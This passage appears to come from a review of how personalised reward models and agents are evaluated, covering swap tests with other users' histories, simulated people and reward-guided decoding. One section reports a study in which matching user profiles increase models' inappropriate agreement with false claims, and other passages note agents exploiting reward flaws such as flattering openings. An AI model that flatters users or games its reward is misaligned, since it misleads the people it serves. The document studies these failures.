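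In an appendix, Eldagla and colleagues compared two shared rewards on PRISM, each a single list of weights on the same 4,096 numbers. The one fitted by logistic regression scored 57.6%, and the shared term from RBD scored 63.3%. This 5.7-point difference probably comes from regularisation and is larger than any gain in the table. A personal method could therefore appear to beat a shared reward just because its shared component was better fitted.

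None of the papers on VRF, MRM and P-GenRM reports a test equivalent to setting RBD's deviations to zero, which would measure how much the personal part of the model contributes. The reported gains for the other recent methods, SPL and P-TTT, are only on simulated people.

These papers do not strictly contradict RBD's null result. VRF trains all of a small language model, so its base functions might capture tastes that Skywork's fixed numbers do not. A real personal effect of about a point on PRISM is therefore possible but unproven.

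### Disagreement between people and consistency within them

How much a personal reward model can add depends on how often people disagree and how consistently each person chooses. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in three datasets, then compared eight methods on them. P-SOUPS simulates people with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The TL;DR data come from the five real annotators who had labelled the most summaries. The paper's version of PersonalLLM treats eight reward models as eight people.

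| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of people dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often each person agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The benefit of personal methods followed this pattern. It was largest on P-SOUPS, while on TL;DR almost all the methods did about as well as the shared reward. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the TL;DR result, because the five annotators had labelled far more pairs than anyone in PRISM.

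The agreement figures for TL;DR are raised by counting each annotator's own vote in the majority. Five people choosing at random would each agree with the majority 69% of the time. The annotators agreed with it 81% to 87% of the time, which is well above chance but leaves more room for differences between annotators than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

The average gain is also a poor guide to who benefits. In PersonalLLM, one simulated person agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the shared reward predicted their preferences poorly. A separate reward model for each person fixed this. A joint model with a learned vector for each person had the best average accuracy but fixed only part of the problem. For new simulated people, a method called GPO came close to the separate models' accuracy with 30 to 300 pairs per person. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing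 person was hardly better than using the shared one.

On the two simulated datasets, training a model on one person's choices also lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning, by up to 20%. On TL;DR, these scores stayed about the same.

Dong, Hu and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared reward's accuracy and the consistency of a person's own choices. They suggest that this consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, but they argue by analogy from Cronbach's alpha. That statistic measures how well the items in a questionnaire agree with one another, not how often a person repeats a choice. Measuring consistency directly would require people to judge the same pairs twice. For TL;DR, the paper's table of datasets has a question mark instead of a figure.

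The repeat rate would limit how accurately any reward model could predict a person's choices. Suppose the person gives their more common answer with the same probability p for every pair, and their second answer does not depend on remembering the first. They repeat a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible model predicts it with probability p. If they repeat 90% of their choices, the maximum accuracy is about 95%. But someone who is certain about 80% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest also repeats 90% of their choices, and no model can predict more than 90% of them. In general, the maximum lies between these two cases, so for a repeat rate of 70% it is between 70% and 82%.

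These ceilings affect how to read RBD's 67% on Community Alignment. If people repeat only 70% of such choices, there may be little left for any reward model to learn. If they repeat 90%, there is a lot left to learn, but a better shared reward could capture some of it. The room for personalisation, as Dong, Hu and colleagues define it, is therefore only an upper limit on what personal rewards can add.

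Community Alignment could help show how much better a personal reward model can predict its owner than a shared one, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. How often a person's choice matches the most common choice among the other annotators estimates how well the best possible shared reward would predict that person. If researchers also asked some of these people to choose again a few weeks later, how often they repeated their choices would estimate the highest accuracy any reward model could reach. The difference between the two estimates would be the most that a personal reward could add on those prompts.

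## Replacing a person's history with someone else's

Eldagla and colleagues could swap one person's fitted reward for another's because their method stores each one separately. Many systems have no separate reward to swap, only a history that the model takes as input. The usual test for these systems is the wrong-user control, which gives the trained system another person's history and measures how far its accuracy falls. This test needs no retraining, but a large fall doesn't prove that the system has learned something about the individual, because the other person's history also covers different topics.

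Suppose Ana writes about food, and a system has to file her article on a Lisbon street market under "food" or "travel". Her six earlier articles help it choose "food", the right answer. If we replace them with articles by Ben, who writes about football, the system may choose "travel" instead. Accuracy falls, but any other food writer's history would have worked as well as Ana's. The system is responding to the topic of the history, and may not be using anything that distinguishes Ana from other food writers.

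In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) addressed this by replacing each history with control histories that resembled it more and more closely, and measuring how much of the drop remained.

### Random, similar and synthetic histories

The experiment used a news task from an older version of the LaMP benchmark. A model assigns an article to one of 15 categories, using six items from the user's history. Always choosing the most common category scores 47.6%. The test set has 1,605 articles from 323 users, 314 of whom also appear in the training data.

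The language model is a frozen Qwen model with 3 billion weights. A small network compresses the six items and the current article into eight vectors of 768 numbers each. The language model receives these vectors before the text, and again through extra connections in nine of its 36 layers. Training adjusts only the small network, the extra connections and the encoder that reads the current article.

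Romanova and colleagues trained this system on users' own histories, then changed only the history at test time. For the random replacement, each user received the history of a randomly chosen other user. For the similar replacement, an algorithm paired users to maximize the total similarity between their histories. Each synthetic history consisted of six articles by several other users, chosen one at a time to bring the articles' average close to that of the real history. A stricter synthetic version also matched the category of each article.

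The similarity in the table is the cosine between the average vectors of the two histories, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Accuracies are averages over three training runs, and small mismatches between columns are due to rounding.

| History at test time | Similarity to own history | Accuracy | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 1 | 79.4% | – |
| Synthetic, same categories | 0.94 | 78.4% | 0.9 |
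| Synthetic | 0.95 | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| Similar user | 0.90 | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| Random user | 0.83 | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| Hidden | – | 74.5% | 4.8 |

Nine-tenths of the fall disappears when the replacement history covers the same topics. It is unclear whether the remaining 0.9 points are a real difference. One method gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8, and another, which uses only the differences between the three runs, gives −0.3 to 2.1. Even a real difference might not reflect anything personal, because a synthetic history combines about six people's articles and may be less coherent than a real one.

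Category names alone account for most of the random-user gap. When the model received only the six category names, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with the user's own category names than with a random user's, which is 86% of the full gap. Always choosing the most common category in the history would score only 43.6%, so the model isn't simply following that rule. But the user's own history, compared with hiding the history, raised accuracy by 9.7 points on articles whose category appeared in it and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the rest.

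### Help from the right history and harm from the wrong one

A wrong-user gap also depends on how much the wrong history misleads the model. Hiding the history avoids this, and by that measure the user's own history adds 4.8 points. But the model had never been trained without a history, so Romanova and colleagues trained a second model with the history hidden throughout. It scored 77.1%, which reduces the benefit of the user's own history to 2.3 points.

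With a random user's history, the first model scored 7.9 points below this baseline. More than three-quarters of the 10.1-point gap therefore comes from the harm done by a history no sensible developer would supply. Synthetic histories also beat the baseline, by 1.1 to 1.4 points, so about half of the 2.3-point gain doesn't require the user's own articles.

The gain was fairly steady, at 2.1, 2.1 and 2.6 points in the three pairs of runs. However, each gain is a difference between separately trained models, which can differ by chance. When Romanova and colleagues repeated one run of a simpler version with the same random seed, its accuracy changed by one point.

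P-GenRM showed the same pattern on PRISM, where the gap between using a person's own history and using someone else's was much larger than the gain over the shared reward.

### People seen and unseen in training

A model trained on a user's data may have memorised which answers usually go with that user's history. To test for this, Romanova and colleagues split the 323 users into two groups, trained on one group at a time and tested on both. The table shows how many points the score falls when someone else's history replaces the user's own, with 95% intervals.

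| Replacement | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Synthetic | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Synthetic, same categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For unseen users, a person's own history had an advantage of 7.9 points over a random user's, but no measurable advantage over a similar user's. A researcher who ran only the random swap would therefore have reported a clear personal effect. The comparison with similar users is inconclusive, because the interval allows a benefit of up to 2.2 points. Each model also learned from only half the users, which may have made it worse at using an unfamiliar history. Romanova and colleagues did not train a no-history model within each group,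 so we don't know how much the histories added for new people.

Another experiment suggests how a model could recognize users. The researchers trained a model after permanently replacing each user's history with a similar user's. Its accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% of the model trained on the correct histories, but fell to 76.1% when they gave it the users' own histories. Another person's articles can apparently identify a user if the same articles always accompany that user. The model may instead have learned what those articles were typically about, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

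In a small test on tagging films, with unseen users and one training run, the model scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Any user's history seemed to be enough to produce the improvement. On four other LaMP tasks (citations, product ratings, headlines and scholarly titles), scores with own and random histories were nearly equal, so there was no gap to grade.

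### From news labels to dialogue

News labelling is a classification task in which the right category depends mostly on the article, and nobody chooses between replies. We therefore can't infer from the figures how much a person's history helps a dialogue agent. People may well differ more in the replies they want than in the categories of their articles.

The random swap has the same weakness with dialogue agents, because people talk to them about different things. In PRISM, one person's history may be about immigration and another's about recipes, even if their tastes are the same. It is still a problem, too, to test a model without a history if it was never trained that way. The pattern also appears when the history isn't compressed into eight vectors. When Romanova and colleagues put the histories into an untrained model's prompt as ordinary text, which is how many dialogue agents receive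 them, the model scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's.

Dialogue data also allow a cleaner swap than news labels do, because reversing the person's recorded choices, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues did, leaves the topics unchanged. The reversed history may not match any real person, so this swap tests whether the system uses the choices but doesn't measure how much the real history helps.

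### Replacing one record at a time

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) match individual records instead of whole histories, and use the comparison in both training and testing. Their method, ENOUGH, builds a short history for each request by adding records from the person's past one at a time until another record would not be worth the extra tokens.

Each record has a context, such as a product review, and an action, such as the score the person gave. To test whether a record is personal, the researchers replace it with records from three other people. The replacements match the original in task, subject, relevance to the request, length and, where possible, date. The researchers don't match records by action, because differences in preference should appear there.

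For each version, they measure how much the record raises the log-probability of the person's real answer. The record's specificity is its own gain minus the average gain of the replacements, with negative gains counted as zero. For example, if Ana's record raises the log-probability by 0.05 per token and the three replacements change it by 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01, the specificity is 0.05 − (0.04 + 0.02 + 0) / 3 = 0.03. Records get this credit only when the complete history predicts the real answer better than no history does. Without this condition, a history that makes the prediction worse could look personal just because other people's records make it even worse.

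The table gives results over six LaMP tasks.

| Records given to the frozen model | Gain over no history, per token |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other people | 0.024 |
| The person's own, with the actions shuffled | 0.018 |
| Random records from other people | 0.012 |
| Another person's whole history | 0.005 |

Replacing a person's records with matched records from strangers preserves 59% of the gain. The remaining 0.017 per token is modest but not trivial, since it makes the person's real headline about 25% more probable if the headline is 13 tokens long. On a combined quality index where the person's own records score 100, matched records score 99.1 and another person's whole history scores 98.0. Swapping the whole history would therefore make the personal effect appear more than twice as large as swapping in matched records does, with a drop of 2.0 points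 instead of 0.9.

Shuffling the actions keeps the person's own material but attaches each action to the wrong context. This did more harm than using a stranger's matched records, so much of the history's value seems to lie in giving the model correct examples of the task. The language model had no training on these tasks, and without a history it had only the instructions. This may be why even a stranger's whole history helped slightly here, although it did harm in the news experiment. A model trained on the tasks without histories might not need the examples, but Liu and colleagues don't compare against one.

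The 0.017 difference could be too high or too low. ENOUGH selects records partly for beating matched replacements, so an ordinary history would probably show a smaller difference. But 12.5% of the selected records were excluded from the comparison because they had no close enough matches, and these may include the most distinctive ones. The differences are also reported without uncertainty intervals, and the benchmark tests later requests by existing users rather than requests by new users.

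Three human annotators compared text from ENOUGH with text from PURPLE, a rival method that always selects five records, for each of 200 headlines and 200 rewritten tweets. They found ENOUGH's text closer to the user's style in 61.3% of the headline comparisons and 60.3% of the tweet comparisons, and PURPLE's closer in 17.7% of each. Their agreement was moderate. Both methods used the right person's history, so the judgements favour ENOUGH's way of selecting records but don't show whether people would notice if the records came from a well-matched stranger.

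### Changing the profile that the evaluator sees

A swap can also test the judge instead of the agent. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, each with a profile of seven coarse facts about the user: feedback habits, age group, price tier of their device, use of AI, stage of life, type of region and schooling. Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered every request with and without the profile, and a trained reward model compared the two replies.

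When this evaluator had no profile, it preferred the reply written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When it saw the user's true profile, it preferred that reply in 54.8%, a drop of 7.7 points. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this drop, which puts the preference at about 59.2%. About 4.4 points of the drop therefore depended on having the right profile, and the other 3.3 also occurred with the wrong one. The replies were identical throughout, so the whole change came from the evaluator.

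An evaluator that knows nothing about the user can therefore undervalue personalised replies. But even with the true profile, it preferred the ordinary reply more often than not. This may be partly because of how the assistants used the profile. Across the seven assistants, those that shortened their replies more when they had a profile did worse (correlation 0.96), which suggests a generic change of style rather than adaptation to the user. The experiment has no replies written for somebody else's profile, so it can't show whether the assistants responded to the particular profile they were given.

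The scrambled profile's effect is surprising, because a profile-shaped text with no content changed the evaluator's accuracy by only 0.1 points in a separate test on 800 pairs of real choices. A likely explanation is that scrambled profiles are often partly right. For example, about two-thirds of users rarely or never give feedback, so another user's profile would often match on that fact. If this explanation is right, the 57% understates how much the right profile matters.

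The separate test gives better evidence that the evaluator uses the profile's contents. The true profile raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% of human annotators, and reversing all seven facts shifted accuracy by 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from pairs in which the better reply had won because it suited the user's preferred style. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect in a stricter check of whether the evaluator's choices fitted the user's technical skill. A description such as "working-age adult in a major city who often uses AI" also fits many people, so at best the evaluator has adapted to a type of user.

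The average win rate also depends on who is in the sample. Personalised replies won 62.8% of comparisons for users who give expressive feedback and 61.3% for users who give critical feedback, but only 38.1% for users who rarely give feedback. They won 45.2% overall and 49.9% when every feedback group counted equally.

### Flattery and matched identities

An agent can respond to the right person without serving them, for instance by telling them what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured inappropriate agreement, where an agent validates a claim, preference or self-assessment it should correct or question. They wrote 3,298 messages to elicit such agreement, each tailored to one of 953 simulated people from PersonaMem-v2. Fourteen models responded to each message, given different kinds of context. A language model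 graded the responses and matched human labels on about 92% of a validation set.

One part of the context was a one-paragraph profile of either the message's intended reader or someone else. The other was a 32,000-token conversation, which could come from the intended reader or someone else and could be mixed with questions on mathematics, science and coding. A conversation made up only of such questions served as a control for length.

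| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +7.0 |
| Someone else's profile | little change |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 |
| Matching profile, then technical conversation | +2.4 |
| Matching profile, then the person's conversation | +3.5 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

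A stranger's profile had little effect on the models, so a profile had to fit the message to matter. A stranger's conversation did increase agreement, but a technical conversation of the same length did not, so some of the effect of conversations seems to come from personal talk of any kind.

The profile result has the same flaw as a random-user swap. Because each message was tailored to one simulated person, the matching profile is also the one relevant to the message's subject. If a nurse claims that a home remedy cured her patients, her profile makes the claim sound more credible. A lorry driver's profile is irrelevant to the claim, but another nurse's might have worked as well as hers. Separating the effect of the individual from that of the subject would require profiles of other people with similar jobs and interests.

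The study also shows why the size of an own-versus-other gap is a poor measure of success. If a matching profile makes an agent accept a user's false claims, the difference between its behaviour with the right profile and with the wrong one will grow, even though the agent has become worse at correcting people.

### A procedure for replacement tests

These studies support a stricter test, and Romanova and colleagues recommend most of its steps. Researchers should keep the trained system fixed and change only the history. Substituting a random user's history is a useful first check, because a system that doesn't react even then is probably ignoring the history. The more informative replacements are a similar user's history and other people's records that match the original in topic, length and date but not in the choices made. Researchers should build these replacements without using the answer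 to the test question. If the history consists of choices between replies, they can also reverse those choices, which keeps the topics the same.

The result can depend on how researchers measure similarity. When Romanova and colleagues rebuilt their replacements with a different text encoder, the gap rose from 1.2 to 1.7 points for synthetic histories and from 3.6 to 4.0 points for similar users. Researchers should therefore build each kind of replacement in several ways.

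The baseline should be the same system trained without any history, on the same people's data and with as much tuning. For a reward model, this baseline is a single reward function shared by everyone. The gain over the baseline estimates how much the history helps, and the results should report it separately from the swap gaps. Hiding the history from a system trained with histories is not an adequate substitute for this baseline.

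Researchers should set some people aside before training and report results for them separately, with a no-history baseline trained on the remaining people. Claims about which individuals benefit need many more test items than usual. In the news experiment, which had about five items per user, a tenth of the users seemed to account for half of the total effect, but a simulation with the same effect for everyone produced almost the same concentration by chance.

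Intervals should account for variation across people, training runs and replacement histories. Treating each answer as independent makes them too narrow, because one person's answers resemble one another. Three training runs are also too few to show how much runs vary. For unseen users in the news task, a person's own history has a 0.65-point advantage over a similar user's, with an interval of about 1.65 points either way. Distinguishing an advantage of that size from zero would require at least six times as many people, or roughly 2,100, even if differences between training runs added no uncertainty.

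## Whether the agent's replies follow the person's reward

A reward model only has to rank existing replies, but an agent has to write new ones. So a reward model that predicts Ana's choices well can still produce an agent that doesn't suit her, like the one in the first section that wrote her 2,000-word replies. Researchers test for this by scoring the agent's own replies, and the result depends on which agents they compare and whose reward they use for scoring.

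### Scoring each agent under each person's reward

Suppose the starting model's replies vary in accuracy and length, independently and each along a bell curve, and we measure both in standard deviations from that model's average. Ana's reward is accuracy + 0.5 × length, and Ben's is accuracy − 0.5 × length. For simplicity, let the shared reward be the average of theirs, which is accuracy alone. With β = 1, the best policy for a reward shifts the average of each quality by its weight in that reward. Ana's agent therefore averages 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on length, so its average score is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 under Ana's reward and 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 under Ben's.

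Suppose instead that neither personal reward model has learned anything about length, but the engineers tuned both more carefully than the shared model. Both personal agents then average 1.25 on accuracy and 0 on length. The table shows the agents' scores in both cases under Ana's and Ben's true rewards.

| Agent | Personal fit: Ana's score | Personal fit: Ben's score | General improvement: Ana's score | General improvement: Ben's score |
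|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the shared reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained for Ana | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Trained for Ben | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In both cases, Ana's agent is worth 1.25 to her, which is 1.25 more than the starting model and 0.25 more than the shared agent, so these comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The cases differ in how much Ben's agent is worth to Ana. Her own-versus-other gap, the value to her of her own agent minus that of Ben's, is 0.50 when the agents fit their owners and zero when they have only become better for everyone. Even when the agents fit their owners, most of Ana's gain is general, because Ben's agent is still worth 0.75 more to her than the starting model, although he has the opposite taste in length.

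The test needs scores from both people. If Ana's agent averaged 1.4 on accuracy and Ben's averaged 1.1 only because hers had a better training run, her own-versus-other gap would be 0.3 even though neither agent had learned anything specific to its person. Ben's gap would be −0.3, so averaging the two gaps removes the effect. The two people's scores must be on a common scale, or the person with the larger numbers dominates the average.

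The scores also must not come from the reward models that trained the agents. Suppose Ana's reward model has wrongly learned a weight of 0.5 for bullet points, when her true weight is −0.5. Her agent's replies then also average 0.5 on bullet points. Her reward model scores these replies at 1.50, but her true reward for them is only 1.00, no higher than for the shared agent's replies.

Scoring each agent under the other person's reward model does not solve this problem. After the penalty for drift, Ana's agent is the best policy for her reward model and Ben's is the best for his. If we add these two facts together, the penalties cancel and leave

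(Ana's agent, Ana's model) + (Ben's agent, Ben's model) ≥ (Ana's agent, Ben's model) + (Ben's agent, Ana's model)

If training finds the best policies, the average own-versus-other gap under the training rewards is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two agents differ, even if the engineers fitted both reward models to coin flips. A sound test needs the person's own judgement or a planted reward. A separate reward model fitted to choices not used in training is a weaker substitute because it may share some of the same errors.

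Published tests often fill only part of such a table. For example, Zhang and colleagues repeated their evaluation of the agents trained with P-GenRM five times. The repeats made each agent's score for its own user more precise, but they didn't show what another person's agent would have scored for that user.

### People made from reward models

Filling in the whole table requires a reward for each person that can score any new reply. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) provides such rewards for simulated people, on whom several of the studies above tested their methods. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models. A setting called α controls how much the people vary. A small α puts nearly all of a person's weight on one model, while a large α gives everyone much the same weights.

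The dataset has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with replies from eight strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Because the replies are all fairly good, the simulated people often disagree about which is best. The most popular reply won a majority of their votes on only about half the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead used a single reward model to score the replies as each of 1,000 described personas, one reply won a majority on close to 90% of prompts.

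With these simulated people, researchers can score an agent's new replies under its owner's true reward and everyone else's, vary the number of past choices, and calculate how far the agent falls short of the best available reply. They could never make these measurements with a real person. Eldagla and colleagues used planted rewards for the same purpose with reward models.

The simulated people are also easier to satisfy than real ones. They always make the same choice between two replies, and they apply the same weights to a poem and a tax question. If all ten reward models score one reply above another, every simulated person prefers that reply. The simulated people also inherit the reward models' mistakes. If a reward model overrates replies that open with a compliment, an agent that learns to open with compliments gives the simulated person exactly what they want, though a real person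 might find it irritating. PersonalLLM therefore can't show whether an agent has exploited a flaw in a reward, because it defines what the person wants by that reward, including its flaws.

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated population gives a faithful picture of human behaviour. They compared its answers to opinion polls with those of the US public. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.839, higher than any language model in an earlier study. But a population can have the right mix of opinions without any member choosing as a real person would. The measure also seems undemanding, because ada, a small early OpenAI model, came within 0.01 of the simulated population's score for some demographic groups.

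An experiment by Zollo and colleagues shows that general improvement can easily be mistaken for personalisation. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions for 1,000 simulated people, with up to five past replies in its prompt, and scored the answers with each person's true reward. The person's favourite replies worked best as examples, but every kind of example was better than none, even the person's least-liked replies falsely labelled as favourites. Zollo and colleagues point out that all eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than Llama-3-8B, so even a disliked reply was worth imitating. The model improved more when the prompt correctly labelled the least-liked replies as disliked.

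### Accurate rewards and the text they produce

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether a more accurate personal reward leads to better text from an agent. They used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the decoder takes the language model's most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest

log π(token | text so far) + λ · r_u(text so far, with the token added)

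where λ sets the strength of the guidance. This requires the reward model to score half-written replies, although most reward models learn only from finished ones.

Their measure, policy accuracy, is the share of a person's held-out pairs in which the reply the person chose has the higher total of this combined score, added up over the whole reply. It can differ from ordinary held-out accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose two replies are equally probable under the language model. As each reply grows, the reward model scores the chosen one 1, 1 and finally 2, and the rejected one 3, 2 and finally 0. The chosen reply has the higher final score, 2 to 0, so the reward model counts as correct. But the rejected reply has the higher total, 5 to 4, so the decoder's scoring rule counts as wrong.

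On a version of the TL;DR summaries with simple two-way differences in style, the two measures often disagreed. The ranges cover three sizes of language model.

| | Held-out accuracy of the reward | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81% |
| Small network for each person, averaged for new people | 77.8% | 53% |
| Shared reward | 73.7% | 59–60% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60–61% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 47–50% |
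| Language model with no reward | – | 62–65% |

Rezk and colleagues summarise the relationship between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that rank in the same order on both measures, minus the share that rank in opposite orders. It was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 to 0.09 with the larger two. A τ of 0.08 means that the more accurate of two reward models also has the higher policy accuracy only 54% of the time. These correlations are rough because they are based on just eight methods. LoRe still beat both the shared reward and the unguided model by a wide margin.

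On PRISM, where the choices come from real people, no personal method clearly beat the shared reward on either measure. The shared reward predicted 64.5% of unseen users' choices, and the best personal method, PReF, predicted 62.7%. The paper's text reports that every personal method had lower policy accuracy than the shared reward, but in its detailed results VPL scored 64% to 66%, level with the shared reward's 64.5%. These policy accuracies come from one test pair for each of 139 people, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

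Rezk and colleagues also explain why PReF looked better on PRISM in its own paper. PReF needs many people to judge the same pair of responses, which PRISM participants did not do, so PReF's developers had GPT-4o-mini simulate the choices of 50 people for each of 1,809 pairs. A method can do well on such data by learning how GPT-4o-mini simulates people.

Policy accuracy measures only how the agent ranks existing replies. To test what an agent writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The agent writes a title for an abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures its single-word overlap with the author's own title on a scale from 0 to 100. In each preference pair, the author's title is the chosen text and the title of a similar abstract is the rejected one. They didn't use a language model to write the rejected titles because, in early tests, simple classifiers had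 learned to detect machine-written text instead of a preference.

These are the results for the largest language model, with 7 billion weights.

| | Held-out accuracy of the reward | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward and no examples | – | 45.46 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 45.96 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.07 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.57 |
| Eight of the author's past choices, picked at random | – | 47.42 |
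| Eight of the author's past choices, on similar topics | – | 48.90 |

Two rewards almost 20 points apart in accuracy produced equally good titles, and two with the same accuracy produced very different ones. Across all the reward-guided methods, ROUGE-1 correlated slightly negatively with both held-out accuracy and policy accuracy.

Part of this may come from the set-up. A reward model can pick the right title by checking which one matches the abstract, and a shared reward does this as well as any personal one, so accuracy on these pairs is a poor measure of whether a reward captures a person's taste. The guidance may also have been very weak. The shared reward, LoRe and the averaged per-person networks gave ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 of one another at each of four model sizes. Three such different rewards would be unlikely to give such close scores if they were changing much of the text.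 Running the same decoder with λ set to zero would show whether any of the half-point gain over the unguided model comes from the rewards.

The study also shows the danger of scoring an agent with its own training reward. The alternating version of LoRe scored its guided titles higher than unguided ones 96% of the time, yet the guided titles were further from the authors' real titles on average. The shared reward scored its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time, but they gained only half a point in ROUGE-1.

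Putting the author's past choices in the prompt beat every reward-guided method with the 3- and 7-billion-weight models, by about 3 points at the larger size. With the two smaller models, it did worse than the shared reward. Rezk and colleagues recommend examples over personal rewards for larger models, which is sensible practical advice. But they did not test another author's examples, so the gain might not be personal. Eight titles by anyone in the same field may teach the model most of what it needs. In Romanova and colleagues' swap tests on scholarly titles, authors' own histories and random ones gave nearly equal scores. Liu and colleagues found that matched records from strangers preserved 59% of the gain from a person's own records.

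These results do not carry over directly to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which need their own experiments. Rezk and colleagues left them out because a training run for every person would cost too much. During reinforcement learning, the reward model usually scores complete replies, as it does when its held-out accuracy is measured, so the difficulty with half-written replies disappears. The agent can still exploit errors in the reward, and long training gives it more opportunity to do so than a decoder has when choosing among a few probable words.

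### A benchmark built from personal criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran one such experiment alongside a newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*. (Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench is a separate benchmark.) They started from LaMP-QA, which contains people's questions, their earlier questions and criteria for what each person wanted from the answer. For each of 2,830 questions, all from different people, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that met the person's criteria and one written to avoid them. A reward model is correct if it ranks the reply that meets the criteria higher.

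This design should isolate personal preference if the replies are otherwise equally good. Five annotators rated all the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated any the annotators found unsatisfactory. The ranges below cover the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Average rating | Chosen replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
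| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the person's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The replies differ most, by far, in how well they suit the person. Ma and colleagues conclude that this is the only difference, but the annotators also found the rejected replies less accurate, less relevant and 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful. A model that simply picks the better answer will therefore often be right.

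This matters for the paper's best-known result, that even the best model reached only 75.94%. Gemini-3-Flash achieved this on questions about lifestyle and personal development, without any information about the person. Ma and colleagues withheld the profiles by default because most reward models have not learned to use them. The score therefore measures how often the model can pick the reply that suits someone using only general good judgement, not how well it personalises.

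Ma and colleagues attribute the accuracy above 50% to overlap between personal criteria and what anybody would want. In their example, someone with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which most good answers would include. Style may also help, since a simple classifier that saw only how often each reply used common words such as "the" and "of" identified the chosen reply 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this reassuringly low, but several of the reward models scored little higher. When they had a language model paraphrase every reply, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so wording alone doesn't explain the models' scores.

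When Gemini-3-Flash received the person's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the criteria add a lot of useful information to general judgement. But the replies were written to meet or avoid those same criteria, so this test nearly gives the model the answers. A real system would have to infer the criteria from the person's history, and their earlier questions may not be enough to infer what they want from the current one.

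Using people's histories gave mixed results. Pasting someone's past questions into a reward model's prompt lowered its accuracy. Training a separate model to infer the person's criteria from the history, then giving those criteria to the reward model, restored the accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Ma and colleagues also fitted five kinds of reward model with and without a persona summary. The summary helped in 12 of 15 comparisons when the reward models were built on a language model with 8 billion weights, but in only 5 when the language model had 3 billion.

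They then tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model improves an agent. They used each of six general reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from a very small Qwen model, and also to train that Qwen model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger Qwen model scored the resulting replies against the person's criteria. The benchmark accuracies below are averages over the three subject areas.

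| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

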